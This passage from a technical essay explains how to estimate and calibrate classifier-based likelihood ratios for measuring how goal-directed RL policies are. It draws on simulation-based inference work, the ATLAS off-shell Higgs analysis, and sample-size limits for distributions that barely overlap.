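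The classifier must also be flexible enough to represent d. A simple classifier can be very inaccurate, even with unlimited data and the right loss. In principle, though, almost any kind of classifier will work. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026), a paper on a software library for simulation-based inference, describes this freedom as an advantage over methods that estimate a probability distribution directly, which often restrict the form of the network.

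Suppose a logistic regression's only input is the number of self-loops in a two-state policy. "Always move" has none, each of the two "go and stay" policies has one, and "always stay" has two. The count determines the true likelihood ratio, because the two policies with one self-loop have the same ratio. But a logistic regression multiplies the odds by the same factor for each additional self-loop, so it can't match the true ratios, which rise from 7/6 to 17/12 and then fall to 0. The best fit gives 2.01 for "always move", 0.89 for the "go and stay" policies and 0.39 for "always stay", so it ranks "always move" first even though the "go and stay" policies have the highest true ratio.

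The training set needs enough examples, and the two processes need to overlap. With γ = 0.9, URS produces "always stay" about 3 per cent of the time, so more than half of 20-policy samples from URS would not contain it. A classifier trained on one of those samples would have no data favouring the correct ratio of 0.12 over a ratio of 0. Dax and colleagues warn that training can become unstable when the distributions barely overlap.

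The examples also have to come from the processes used to define G. URS picks uniformly at random among a reward function's optimal policies, but in larger worlds nobody can list all of those policies, so researchers train a policy on the reward function instead. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), a follow-up to the blog post, concedes that the sampling is then no longer uniform. The formula still holds, but p₁ becomes the probability that this training method produces the policy.

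Finally, the evaluator must encode a new policy in the same way as the training policies. Suppose the training set records 1 for staying and 0 for moving, first for state A and then for state B. "Always stay" is then (1, 1). If the evaluator instead records 1 for actions that lead to A and 0 for actions that lead to B, the same policy becomes (1, 0), which in the training set means "go to A and stay". The classifier would return 17/29, and the evaluator would report a ratio of 17/12 for a policy whose true ratio is 0.

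### Accuracy and correct ratios

People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of examples it sorts correctly. In the two-state world, the best possible accuracy is 62.5 per cent, because both processes often produce the same policies. The best strategy assigns "always stay" to UPS and everything else to URS, which is right for every policy from URS and for a quarter of those from UPS.

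Rizvi and colleagues' normal distributions overlap even more, so the best possible accuracy is only 54 per cent. Yet with a million samples and the cross-entropy loss, the average error in the ratio was about 0.008, while most of the true ratios lie between 0.67 and 1.5. A classifier can therefore give accurate ratios even when its classification accuracy is near chance.

A classifier can also reach the best possible accuracy when its ratios are far off. Suppose it returns 0.01 for "always stay" and 0.99 for the other three policies. It classifies 62.5 per cent of examples correctly, but it implies a ratio of 99 for policies whose true ratios are 17/12 and 7/6. Accuracy is just as uninformative when the classes are easy to separate, because outputs of 0.99 and 0.9999 count as the same decision even though they imply ratios of 99 and 9,999.

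An evaluator can detect the overconfident classifier from its cross-entropy loss, which averages 1.73, compared with 0.60 for the ideal outputs and 0.69 for a classifier that always returns 0.5. However, the evaluator also needs to know the lowest achievable loss, which nobody can calculate without already knowing the likelihood ratios. The minimum is 0.60 in the two-state world, but in another world a loss of 0.60 might mean that the classifier had missed most of the available information.

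### Summaries that preserve the ratio

Cranmer and colleagues proved that a classifier's output doesn't have to equal d. Their theorem concerns any score that reduces each object to one number. If the score is monotonic in the likelihood ratio, meaning that it always rises with the ratio or always falls as the ratio rises, then

P(score | URS) / P(score | UPS) = p₁ / p₀

The researcher can therefore replace the whole object with its score without changing the likelihood ratio. Policies that share a score all have the same ratio r, so each is r times as probable under URS as under UPS. Their total probability is then also r times as large under URS.

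A classifier whose outputs are wrong can still be used to estimate a likelihood ratio. The researcher draws fresh policies from both processes, records how often each score occurs under each process, and divides one frequency by the other. Matching a classifier's output probabilities to observed frequencies in this way is called calibration. It requires estimating only the distribution of the score, a single number, which is much easier than estimating the distribution of whole policies.

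Calibration can correct large errors in the logistic regression on self-loops. The classifier's score for the "go and stay" policies corresponds to a ratio of 0.89. But 34 out of 48 policies from URS and 24 out of 48 from UPS get that score, so the calibrated ratio is 34/24 = 17/12, which is correct. Calibration also recovers the true ratios of 7/6 and 0 from the other two scores. The scores are not in the same order as the true ratios, but calibration still works because the proof needs only a one-to-one match between scores and ratios. A method that assumed that higher scores mean higher ratios would incorrectly assign 4/3 to every policy except "always stay".

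Cranmer and colleagues tested calibration on two very similar distributions. One was a mixture of two bell curves, and the other was the same mixture with 5 per cent replaced by a third. No classifier could tell them apart more than 52.5 per cent of the time. The raw output of a neural network gave poor ratios. Calibration improved them greatly, and splitting the problem into comparisons between individual bell curves improved them further. The researchers then used approximate ratios to estimate the 5 per cent share in 1,000 artificial datasets. The estimates were unbiased and varied only slightly more than estimates from the exact likelihood.

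If a classifier gives the same score to objects with different likelihood ratios, calibration can't recover those ratios. Cranmer and colleagues write that the analysis then loses power but remains valid. Suppose physicists announce a new particle only when a score exceeds some threshold, and want false announcements in at most one experiment in a thousand. Even with a crude score, they can set the threshold by simulating experiments without the particle, but they will miss real particles more often. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, for a given rate of false announcements, a test based on the exact likelihood ratio misses the fewest real particles.

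### The ratio of a feature

Validity in this sense concerns error rates over many cases. An evaluator who wants to know how strongly one policy points to URS needs the likelihood ratio for that policy, and a well-calibrated classifier can estimate that ratio incorrectly.

Suppose the only input to a classifier for the two-state world is whether the policy stays in A. Under URS, with rewards on transitions and γ near 1, a policy stays in A with probability 17/48, and under UPS it does so with probability 1/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71, and the ideal output is 17/41. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 17 out of 41 policies with this output come from URS. But the two policies that stay in A have different true ratios. "Go to A and stay" has a ratio of 17/12, which is mild evidence for URS, while "always stay" has a ratio of 0, which rules URS out.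 The classifier's output is mild evidence against URS for both.

The value 17/24 is the average of 17/12 and 0. A feature's ratio is always the average of the ratios of the policies that have it, weighted by how often the less goal-directed process produces each policy. Moving in A, for example, has a ratio of 31/24, the average of 17/12 for "go to B and stay" and 7/6 for "always move".

More training data would not help, because 17/24 is already the correct output when the classifier's only input is that the agent stays in A. An evaluator who has the whole policy and reports 17/24 ignores what the agent does in B.

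In one test, Cranmer and colleagues used a poorly trained but well-calibrated classifier and found that its errors were detectable. They weighted samples from one distribution by the estimated ratios. Accurate ratios should make the weighted samples look like samples from the other distribution, but a second classifier could still tell the two sets apart. In the two-state world, weighting policies from UPS by the feature's likelihood ratio would give "always stay" about 18 per cent of the total weight, although URS never produces it.

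### The experiment on ten-state worlds

Xu and Rivera's main test of the method used random worlds with ten states, four actions in each state and a discount factor of 0.9. Taking a given action in a given state always led to the same next state, and each state had at least one action that stayed in that state. They generated 10,000 worlds. In half of them they drew sparse rewards as in USS and solved for an optimal policy, and in the other half they picked the actions at random. The task was to tell which policies were optimal without seeing the rewards.

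They tried a logistic regression and a neural network with three layers of 64 units, and gave them three kinds of input:

- the policy as a list of actions, with the full table of transitions and the discount factor
- the number of steps from each starting state until the policy enters a loop, and the length of that loop
- the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and whether the policy takes a self-loop.

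To see how much the results varied by chance, they trained 30 classifiers for each kind of input.

The distance to a loop was the third most useful feature, after self-loops and the number of reachable states. Combining features added only about 1 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. The neural network did not do significantly better than the logistic regression. Xu and Rivera conclude from this that the task needs a different kind of network. They write that the first kind of input contains all the information about the world and the policy but needs more processing before a classifier can use it. Including the transition table made no practical difference. The blog post reports roughly similar results for URS against UPS.

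The same classifiers and features could not separate USS from URS. Xu, Ngo and Soto found this a little surprising, since G(USS : URS) is G(USS : UPS) divided by G(URS : UPS), and the classifiers had worked for both of those comparisons. But they also report that the two ratios were nearly equal in these worlds. If a policy is four times as likely under USS as under UPS, and four times as likely under URS as under UPS, the quotient is 1, so the ideal output is 0.5 and even a perfect classifier would perform at chance.

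The ratios may also have differed without the classifiers detecting it. In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, the ratios for the sparsest form of USS against URS range from 0.7 to 4.3, yet the best possible accuracy is only about 59 per cent. Low accuracy alone can't show whether the two processes are nearly identical or the classifier is inadequate.

The same doubt applies to an experiment by Rajcic and Søgaard. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers failed. They argue that a goal can be realised in so many ways that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in the weights, though they grant that the choice of classifier might explain the failure. Their result applies only to raw weights, and a classifier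 trained on each network's outputs for a fixed set of inputs might have succeeded, since the two tasks used different data.

In the less regular worlds with randomised transition probabilities, no optimal policy came up more than three times in 10,000 draws, so Xu and Rivera concluded that optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all policies. More sparsity did not make the spread less even. Worlds with random but deterministic transitions gave a similar, slightly weaker result.

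If these worlds also had ten states and four actions, this count is weak evidence. If URS could produce only a tenth of the million or so policies, all equally often, G would be 10 for those policies and 0 for the rest, and a perfect classifier would be 95 per cent accurate. But the most common policy among 10,000 draws would still usually come up only three times. Counting matching pairs would be more informative, because 10,000 draws should give about 48 pairs if they are spread evenly over all policies and about 480 if they are spread evenly over a tenth of them.

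### Which ratio these features estimate

Each example in the ten-state experiment pairs a policy with its world. Both classes draw worlds from the same distribution, so the probability of the world cancels in the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. An ideal classifier given the policy and the transition table would therefore return the ratio for that policy in that world, which is what G is supposed to be.

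A classifier that receives only the number of self-loops estimates an average of the ratio over all policies with that number and over all the random worlds. This average can hide large differences even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose that each state has exactly one self-loop and that optimal policies have at most one in total, as they do for a far-sighted agent that can get from any state to any other. About 24 per cent of random policies also have at most one. Checking only whether a policy has at most one self-loop would sort 88 per cent of examples correctly, and the ratio for that feature would be 1/0.244, or about 4.1.

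Some policies with that score are never optimal. For example, one policy cycles through five of the states if it starts in one of them, and through the other five otherwise. With random rewards, one cycle almost certainly gives more reward than the other, so a far-sighted agent would leave the worse one. The policy's true ratio is 0, but the classifier gives it 4.1 because it has no self-loops.

Adding the distance to a loop and the loop's length as inputs means the average covers fewer policies, because these inputs separate some policies that have the same number of self-loops. The inputs still omit most of the transition table, so they can't show whether the agent passed up a better route.

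Supplying the whole table solves that problem only if the classifier can use it. A logistic regression adds up separate contributions from the policy's actions and the table's entries. But whether an action is a self-loop depends on the action and the table together, and whether a policy leads to a good loop depends on a chain of such combinations. Xu and Rivera suggest using a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections between states.

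## Calibration: testing and repairing the estimated ratio

A classifier can give wrong ratios even if its inputs describe each policy completely, for instance because it had too few training examples or training ended at a poor solution. An evaluator can test the ratios on new policies from the two processes and correct some of the errors. But most of these tests check averages over many policies, and the evaluator usually wants the ratio for a single policy.

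### Averages and single policies

Calibration is a property of groups, so a calibrated classifier can still give the wrong ratio for individual policies. If a classifier is calibrated, 80 per cent of the policies it scores at 0.8 come from URS. When each process supplies half of the examples, a classifier that returns 0.5 for every policy is perfectly calibrated, but its implied ratio of 1 is wrong for all four policies in the two-state world with rewards on transitions and γ near 1. The previous section's classifier that sees only whether the agent stays in A is another example.

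Checking the estimate for a single policy requires its true ratio, which is usually unknown. Dax and colleagues write that almost all validation methods in simulation-based inference are necessary but not sufficient. An accurate method passes them, but an inaccurate one may too. They recommend combining several tests, but say this still gives no formal guarantee.

### Tests on fresh policies

The most common test is the reliability curve. The evaluator draws equal numbers of new policies from URS and UPS, groups those with similar classifier outputs, and plots the share of each group that came from URS against the group's average output. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. The overconfident classifier from the previous section returns 0.99 for every policy except "always stay". This group includes all the policies from URS and three quarters of those from UPS. Only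 57 per cent of the group therefore comes from URS, and its point lies far below the diagonal.

The curve is hard to read near its ends, where nearly equal outputs correspond to very different ratios. Plotting the logarithm of the ratio instead spreads these cases out.

Exact outputs also satisfy a balance identity: their mean on policies from URS and their mean on policies from UPS add up to 1. The exact output for a policy is p₁/(p₁ + p₀), and adding the two means weights it by p₁ + p₀. The product is p₁, which sums to 1 over all policies. In the two-state world, the exact outputs average 0.572 on URS and 0.428 on UPS. The overconfident classifier's outputs average 0.990 and 0.745, which add up to 1.735.

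Averaging the ratios gives a similar check, because exact values of G(URS : UPS) average 1 over policies from UPS. The overconfident classifier's ratios average 74. The inverse ratio averages 1 over policies from URS only if URS can produce every policy that UPS can. In the two-state world it averages 3/4, because URS never produces "always stay".

The most demanding test is the reweighting test that Cranmer and colleagues used on their poorly trained classifier. The evaluator weights each policy from UPS by its estimated ratio, then trains a new classifier to distinguish the weighted UPS policies from URS policies. If the ratios are right, the new classifier can do no better than chance.

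The table gives the results for five classifiers in the two-state world, assuming unlimited test policies. The "lopsided" classifier returns 0.8 for both "go and stay" policies, 0.06 for "always move" and 0 for "always stay".

| Classifier | Sum of mean outputs | Mean ratio under UPS | Best accuracy of a fresh classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ideal | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| always returns 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 62.5% |
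| sees only the action in A | 1 | 1 | 60.4% |
| overconfident | 1.735 | 74 | 52.1% |
| lopsided | 1 | 2.02 | 64.2% |

The lopsided classifier satisfies the balance identity because its overestimates for some policies cancel its underestimates for others. The classifier that is given only the action in A satisfies both identities and has a perfect reliability curve. Only the reweighting test detects the problem, and only if the fresh classifier is given more of the policy. A fresh classifier that was also given only the action in A would do no better than chance, since the reweighted set has the right share of policies that stay there. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) suggests using larger networks for this test than for the original ratios.

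The overconfident classifier's ratios are far too high, but it nearly passes the reweighting test because the evaluator scales the weights to sum to the size of the set. This scaling removes any error common to all the ratios. The mean ratio before scaling shows that error directly.

When a fresh classifier does separate the sets, its accuracy doesn't show what went wrong. Dax and colleagues suggest looking at the fresh classifier's own ratios, because extreme values can point to specific failures. For example, they might show that the errors are concentrated among policies with no self-loops.

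### Repairing the ratios

The evaluator repairs the estimated ratio by correcting the conversion from classifier outputs to ratios, leaving the classifier unchanged. The repair requires policies that were not used in training, and testing it requires further policies.

The simplest method is the calibration described in the previous section, with similar outputs grouped into histogram bins. If a bin contains 30 per cent of the policies from URS and 5 per cent of those from UPS, every policy in that bin gets a ratio of 6. Narrow bins contain few policies, so their ratios are noisy, while wide bins combine policies whose ratios differ.

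Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data, assuming only that a higher output never means a lower ratio. It sorts the held-out policies by output and calculates the share from URS at each output. Wherever this share falls as the output rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and uses their joint share, repeating until the share no longer falls.

The logistic regression on self-loops breaks that assumption. The share from URS is 34/58 for the "go and stay" policies but 14/26 for "always move", which has a higher output. Isotonic regression therefore merges the two groups into one with a share of 48/84, so both get the incorrect ratio of 4/3 mentioned in the previous section.

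Cranmer and colleagues recommend classifiers whose outputs vary smoothly, such as neural networks. Methods based on decision trees return outputs in steps, which can distort the estimated ratio when the training set is small.

Both repairs become unreliable at the top of the scale. If no held-out policy from UPS falls into the highest group, the estimated ratio is infinite because the sample was too small to measure the true ratio. Adding one imaginary policy from each process to every group keeps the ratios finite.

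### The cost of a wrong ratio

Forensic scientists have a similar problem with software that compares, say, two voice recordings and returns a likelihood ratio for their coming from the same speaker. They test it on pairs whose origin they know and summarise the results with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. For policies it would be

Cllr = ½ × [mean over URS of log₂(1 + 1/G) + mean over UPS of log₂(1 + G)]

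where G is the estimated ratio. A ratio of 100 costs 0.014 bits if the policy came from URS and 6.7 bits if it came from UPS. A method that always returns a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1. Any method with a Cllr above 1 does harm, because a user would do better to ignore it. Replacing G with f/(1 − f), where f is the classifier's output, turns Cllr into the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits instead of nats.

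Forensic scientists also recalculate Cllr after applying isotonic regression to the test results. The remaining Cllr measures how poorly the scores separate the two classes, and the reduction measures the calibration error. For the overconfident classifier, Cllr falls from 2.50 to 0.86, which is practically the ideal value in the two-state world. Almost all of its excess over the ideal therefore comes from bad calibration, which a repair can remove. The classifier whose only input is the action in A has a Cllr of 0.98 before and after, so improving it requires better inputs. With few test policies, isotonic regression partly fits noise and makes the remaining Cllr too low.

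### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Researchers in simulation-based inference have tested learned ratios on many problems and often found them overconfident. They usually infer a simulator's parameters, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, from data. The result is a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible parameter values. Researchers often report a credible region, such as the smallest set of values with a total probability of 95 per cent.

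Neural ratio estimation, one of the main methods, uses the same technique as G. It trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from randomly shuffled pairs. The classifier's output can be converted into the probability of the data under given parameters divided by its average probability under all parameters.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested this method and six others in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* by measuring expected coverage, the share of repetitions in which a credible region contains the true parameters. In each repetition, they drew parameters from the prior, simulated data from them and calculated the region. A method is overconfident if its 95 per cent regions contain the true parameters less often than that, say 85 per cent of the time, and conservative if they contain them more often.

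The seven benchmarks were:

- an artificial problem with a simple simulator but a complicated posterior
- particle collisions that depend on Fermi's constant
- an infection spreading across a grid
- customers waiting in a queue
- populations of predators and prey
- streams of stars disturbed by dark matter
- gravitational waves from colliding black holes.

Hermans and colleagues trained the methods on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and checked credible regions from 5 to 95 per cent. Neural ratio estimation and neural posterior estimation, which learns the posterior directly, produce an estimator that works for any observation. For these methods, the researchers trained five networks per setting and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. The other five methods must be rerun for each observation, so the researchers repeated the procedure for 300 observations. Evaluating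 one such method on the common benchmarks took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for a method that works for any observation.

Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The errors tended to be worse with few simulations and for methods that must be retrained for each new observation, but even many simulations did not guarantee good coverage. The problems had at most three parameters of interest, and Hermans and colleagues expect similar or larger errors with more.

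Averaging five networks trained on the same data from different random starting points gave consistently higher coverage than the average single network, but the ensemble could still be overconfident. Training each network on a different resample of the data did not always help, possibly because each resample contained fewer distinct examples.

With only two policy-generating processes, credible regions aren't very useful. The nearest equivalent is to take all policies for which the classifier outputs at least 0.95 and check that at least 95 per cent of them come from URS.

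Hermans and colleagues prefer conservative errors because wrongly excluding a plausible value can mislead research, while failing to exclude an implausible one does less damage. The fresh-classifier test can't distinguish conservative errors from overconfident ones. In one of their examples, an overconfident posterior and a conservative one were equally easy to tell from the true posterior. For policies, a conservative classifier returns ratios too close to 1. This protects an evaluator from exaggerating the evidence, but it might cause someone screening for dangerous goal-directed systems to miss one.

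### Balanced ratio estimation

Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, turned the balance identity into a training method. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

λ × (mean output on class 1 + mean output on class 0 − 1)²

The exact classifier is balanced, so the penalty does not change the best solution. The number λ determines how strongly training enforces the identity.

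They also proved that, for any balanced classifier, the exact output divided by the estimated output averages at least 1 over examples from class 1. The same holds for class 0, with one minus each output. They conclude that a balanced classifier tends to be less confident than the exact one, but only on average. The lopsided classifier shows how weak this condition can be. It is perfectly balanced, and the exact output divided by its output averages about 3.1 over policies from URS. Yet it exaggerates the likelihood ratio for 71 per cent of those policies, and the average is high only because its output for "always move" is much too low.

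Balanced ratio estimation did better in experiments than the theorem alone suggests. Delaunoy and colleagues compared it with ordinary ratio estimation on benchmarks from particle physics, epidemiology, queueing theory, population dynamics and astronomy, again with 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. They measured coverage on 10,000 new simulations and averaged it over five training runs. The ordinary method was often overconfident, especially with few simulations. With λ = 100, the balanced method was conservative on every benchmark at every number of simulations.

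The balanced method also extracted less information from the same data, because it gave the true parameters a lower probability density. The gap closed as the number of simulations grew. On the particle-collision problem with 1,024 simulations, the estimates became conservative at a λ of about 25. When λ was about 1,000 or more, the classifier's outputs moved towards 0.5 for every input, which satisfies the identity but carries no information. Delaunoy and colleagues advise starting with a small λ and raising it until the estimates are conservative. Their theory applies to any two-class task, so the penalty could be used for URS and UPS without modification.

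In his dissertation, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2024), Delaunoy still recommends balancing as a simple first remedy that adds little computation. He finds that it can be insufficient when very few simulations are available. For those cases he uses Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks that fit the data about equally well. Given a suitable prior over the networks, the averaged estimates were conservative or only slightly overconfident with as few as about ten simulations.

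Bayesian neural networks can need several orders of magnitude more simulations to become as informative as ordinary networks. Reducing the influence of the prior helps, but brings back some overconfidence. Each prediction in Delaunoy's experiments also averaged 100 networks. He considers the extra computation worthwhile when simulations take far more computation than predictions. He tested the method on cosmological simulations, using 1,800 for training and 200 for testing from a full set of 44,100 that had taken more than 35 million processor hours. A single network could be overconfident when data were scarce, while the Bayesian networks were conservative.

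Neither remedy guarantees anything about a single case. Delaunoy discusses conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to adjust regions. It guarantees their coverage with a limited sample, but again only on average over cases. He cites a proof that, when observations are continuous, no method can guarantee coverage for each one without assumptions about the distribution. He suggests that scientists who rely on approximate inference should call a rejected model improbable rather than refuted, and return to it if they later doubt the approximation.

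### The ATLAS measurement

The ATLAS Collaboration, which operates a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, used classifier ratios to study "off-shell" Higgs bosons, which have a mass well above the usual 125 GeV. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024) covers those that decay into two Z bosons and then into four electrons or muons. Other processes produce the same particles, and their quantum interference with the Higgs process partly cancels the signal. The best summary quantity for one signal strength is therefore not the best for another.

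In earlier analyses, physicists sorted events into bins by a single quantity and counted simulated events in each bin. With this method, a badly trained classifier makes the measurement less sensitive but doesn't bias it. If physicists instead use a network's ratios directly, errors in the ratios can bias the measured signal strength, so the ratios have to be much more accurate.

ATLAS trained classifiers on 14 observed quantities per event to separate each physical process from a common reference process. A formula from theory combines the resulting ratios for any signal strength. Each ratio was the average of an ensemble with 100 to 700 networks in total, each with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. Processes very different from the reference needed the larger ensembles. The collaboration divided the simulated events into ten parts so that no network evaluated events from its own training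 set, because that overlap would have led to overconfident ratios for rare events. In a simplified version of the analysis, with 500 networks in an ensemble, training took about 4,000 hours on graphics processors.

The validation used most of the tests described above, together with some for the measurement as a whole:

1. The physicists compared the networks' ratios with ratios from counting simulated events, for signal strengths of 0.3 and 1.7 times the prediction of the Standard Model of particle physics.
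2. They reweighted events simulated at the predicted strength to resemble events at the other two strengths, and compared the distributions of many quantities, including some that the networks had never received as inputs.
3. They trained another network to separate reweighted events from real simulations, and it found no difference.
4. They estimated the signal strength in simulated datasets with known strengths and recovered the correct values, even after replacing the simulator for one important background process with another.

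The collaboration tried adding calibration layers, which adjust a network's outputs after training. The layers improved calibration but could worsen results on the other tests, and large ensembles were well calibrated without them, so the collaboration left them out.

The standard formulas for turning a likelihood ratio into a confidence interval do not hold exactly for this measurement, because interference can give the likelihood two peaks and the model does not allow a negative signal strength. ATLAS therefore simulated many complete experiments at each signal strength and used the spread of their results to set the limits. Bias left in the networks' ratios can also invalidate the standard formulas, which is another reason to use simulations. The analysis included 127 nuisance parameters for uncertainties in the detector and the theory. ATLAS estimated the signal strength as 0.87, with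 an uncertainty of +0.75 and −0.54. Limited simulation and randomness in training contributed less than 0.01 to that uncertainty.

The expected significance of the evidence for off-shell Higgs bosons was 1.3 standard deviations, up from 0.5 in an earlier histogram-based analysis of the same data. Expected significance is what the Standard Model predicts for a typical dataset. The observed significance rose from 0.8 to 2.5. If off-shell Higgs bosons did not exist, chance would produce a result of at least 2.5 standard deviations about 0.6 per cent of the time. The expected figures are the fairer measure of the improvement because the observed result was partly luck. According to the Standard Model, only 11 per cent of such datasets would give evidence at least as strong.

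### Testing ratios for policies

All the tests on fresh policies need only new draws from the two processes, so researchers can already run them wherever they can generate policies. Drawing a policy from UPS takes almost no compute because it only requires picking actions at random. Drawing one from URS takes little compute in a ten-state world, but it may take a whole training run if the policy is a neural network. The ATLAS approach of training hundreds of networks per ratio is also practical for small classifiers like those in Xu and Rivera's experiments.

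An evaluator can detect exaggerated ratios with few policies. Since the exact ratio averages 1 over UPS, at most 1 per cent of policies from UPS can have an exact ratio of 100 or more. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 policies from UPS and the classifier gives eight or more of them a ratio of at least 100. If the classifier's ratios were correct, this would happen at most about 1 per cent of the time.

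Confirming a ratio of 100 takes many more policies. The evaluator collects the policies with estimated ratios near 100 and checks that this group is 100 times as common under URS as under UPS. If the ratio is correct and the group contains half of all policies from URS, it contains only one in 200 from UPS. Precision depends mainly on how many policies from UPS fall into the group. About eight of these are enough to measure the ratio to within a factor of two with 95 per cent confidence, and a standard error of 10 per cent requires about 100.

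| Share of URS policies in the group | UPS policies needed, within a factor of two | UPS policies needed, standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| 1/10 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| 1/100 | 80,000 | 1,000,000 |

The evaluator needs far fewer held-out policies from URS, which helps because they are harder to produce. To confirm a ratio of 1/100, the evaluator would instead need far more policies from URS than from UPS. Xu and Rivera's ten-state experiment had 5,000 policies from UPS. If all of them had been available for testing, about 25 would have fallen into a group that contained half of the URS policies, and the estimated ratio would have had a standard error of about 20 per cent. If no held-out UPS policy falls into the group, the evaluator can only state a lower bound on the ratio. For example, if the group contains half of the URS policies and none of 6,000 UPS policies,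 the ratio is at least 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

The reweighting test also loses precision when the ratios are large. If half the policies from URS have a ratio of 100, then about 50 out of 10,000 policies from UPS carry half the total weight. The reweighted set is then no more informative than about 200 equally weighted policies.

These counts confirm an average for a group, but in small worlds we can check a single policy. In a ten-state world with four actions, UPS gives each of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies the same probability, so only the probability under URS is unknown. A policy with a ratio of 100 appears about once in 10,500 draws from URS. A million solved reward functions would produce it about 95 times, enough to measure its ratio to within about 10 per cent. A policy with a ratio of 1 would appear only about once, so the method works best for high ratios. It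 fails in large worlds. With 100 states and four actions there are about 10⁶⁰ policies, and even one with an enormous ratio would probably never appear.

In such a world, an evaluator who doubts the ratios can instead calibrate the result, as in the last step of the ATLAS analysis, by drawing 10,000 policies from UPS and counting how many score at least as high as the policy under test. If 20 do, random policies score that high about 0.2 per cent of the time, even if the classifier's ratios are badly wrong. This figure is not a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out how often URS produces such a score. If URS also did so only 0.2 per cent of the time, the score would not be evidence for either process.

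## Classifier capacity, sample size and processes that barely overlap

Calibration corrects how a classifier's scores convert into likelihood ratios, but it can't recover differences between policies if the classifier never learned to detect them. How much it learns depends partly on its capacity (the range of patterns it can represent) and partly on how many policies it trains on. The number of training policies it needs rises very steeply as the two processes that generate them overlap less.

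### Too little capacity and too much

A classifier with too little capacity gives the same output to policies it should separate, which usually pulls their ratios towards 1. Suppose one policy has a ratio of 1,000 and 99 others have a ratio of 0, and the classifier can't tell them apart. UPS produces all 100 equally often, so the best single ratio for the group is their average, 10. Such a classifier can also exaggerate some ratios, as the logistic regression on self-loops did for "always move", and more data doesn't correct either error.

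Too much capacity has the opposite effect if there are few examples. A single ten-state world with four actions has about a million policies. Suppose a classifier has a separate adjustable output for each policy and is trained on 5,000 policies from URS and 5,000 from UPS. Only about 24 pairs of policies will match across the two sets. Almost all the training policies therefore appear in one set only, so training pushes their outputs to 0 or 1 and their ratios to zero or infinity. The classifier learns nothing about the 99 per cent of policies that are in neither set.

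Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, describe the same tendency in general terms. On a finite training set, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the estimated log ratio is large and positive for every example of one class and large and negative for every example of the other. The true log ratio minimizes the loss only when the samples are large.

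The usual precaution is to stop training when the loss on held-out policies starts to rise. This works only if the held-out set contains policies that the classifier gets wrong, but it may contain none if the processes barely overlap.

### Two bell curves

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, show the problem with two normal distributions that have a variance of 1 and means of m and −m. The exact log ratio at a point x is

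−(x − m)²/2 + (x + m)²/2 = 2mx

A logistic regression estimates the log ratio as w₀ + w₁x, so it can represent the true log ratio exactly, with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 2m. Any error must therefore come from the sample rather than the classifier's capacity.

If m is large, all the samples from the right-hand distribution will probably lie to the right of all the samples from the left-hand one. Any threshold in the gap separates them perfectly. Making the slope w₁ steeper around that threshold moves every output closer to the correct 0 or 1, which lowers the loss, so no finite slope is best. With m = 3, the true ratio at x = 1 is e⁶, or about 400. A fitted slope of 20 would give about 485 million, and further training would increase it. A penalty on steep slopes keeps the estimate finite, but the strength of the penalty largely determines the estimated ratio.

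The slope keeps growing unless some samples fall on the wrong side of the middle. Choi and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for this to happen is exponential in m². The table also gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio over samples from the right-hand distribution and here equals 2m².

| m | Divergence (nats) | Share of samples on the wrong side | Samples per class to expect ten there |
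|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 63 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.3% | 440 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.13% | 7,400 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.003% | 316,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.00003% | 35 million |

With m = 3 and 50 samples per class, a threshold separates the two sets at least 97 per cent of the time. If the researcher then draws another 50 per class as a test, all 100 fall on the correct side of zero about seven times out of eight. The researcher therefore usually sees perfect accuracy and no sign of a problem in the held-out loss.

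### The 20-nat limit

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that estimates from a single classifier often become severely inaccurate when the divergence exceeds about 20 nats, which corresponds to a ratio of 485 million. They call the gap between such distributions a "density chasm".

To find the cause, they chose a problem in which little else could go wrong: distinguishing two normal distributions, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one millionth. The classifier had the correct form and a single adjustable number, so they could find its best value by trying a grid of values. The value that best fit 10,000 samples was still far from the true one. Only about one sample in 630,000 from the broad distribution lands within two standard deviations of the narrow peak, so the training set almost certainly contained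 no samples from the broad distribution there. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially, and other common loss functions had the same problem.

The divergence of the narrow distribution from the broad one is only 13.3 nats, so 20 nats is a rule of thumb rather than a safe limit. How the distributions differ also matters, since the bell curves in the table still overlap enough to be useful at 18 nats with 10,000 samples.

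In another of their experiments, a single classifier had to distinguish vectors made of correlated pairs of numbers from vectors of independent numbers. With a correlation of 0.8, each pair adds only 0.51 nats to the divergence, but 40 pairs add more than 20. Above 20 nats, the classifier's estimates of the divergence were badly wrong. Similarly, a policy's slight preferences in each of many states can add up to a very large ratio for the whole policy.

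### Telescoping

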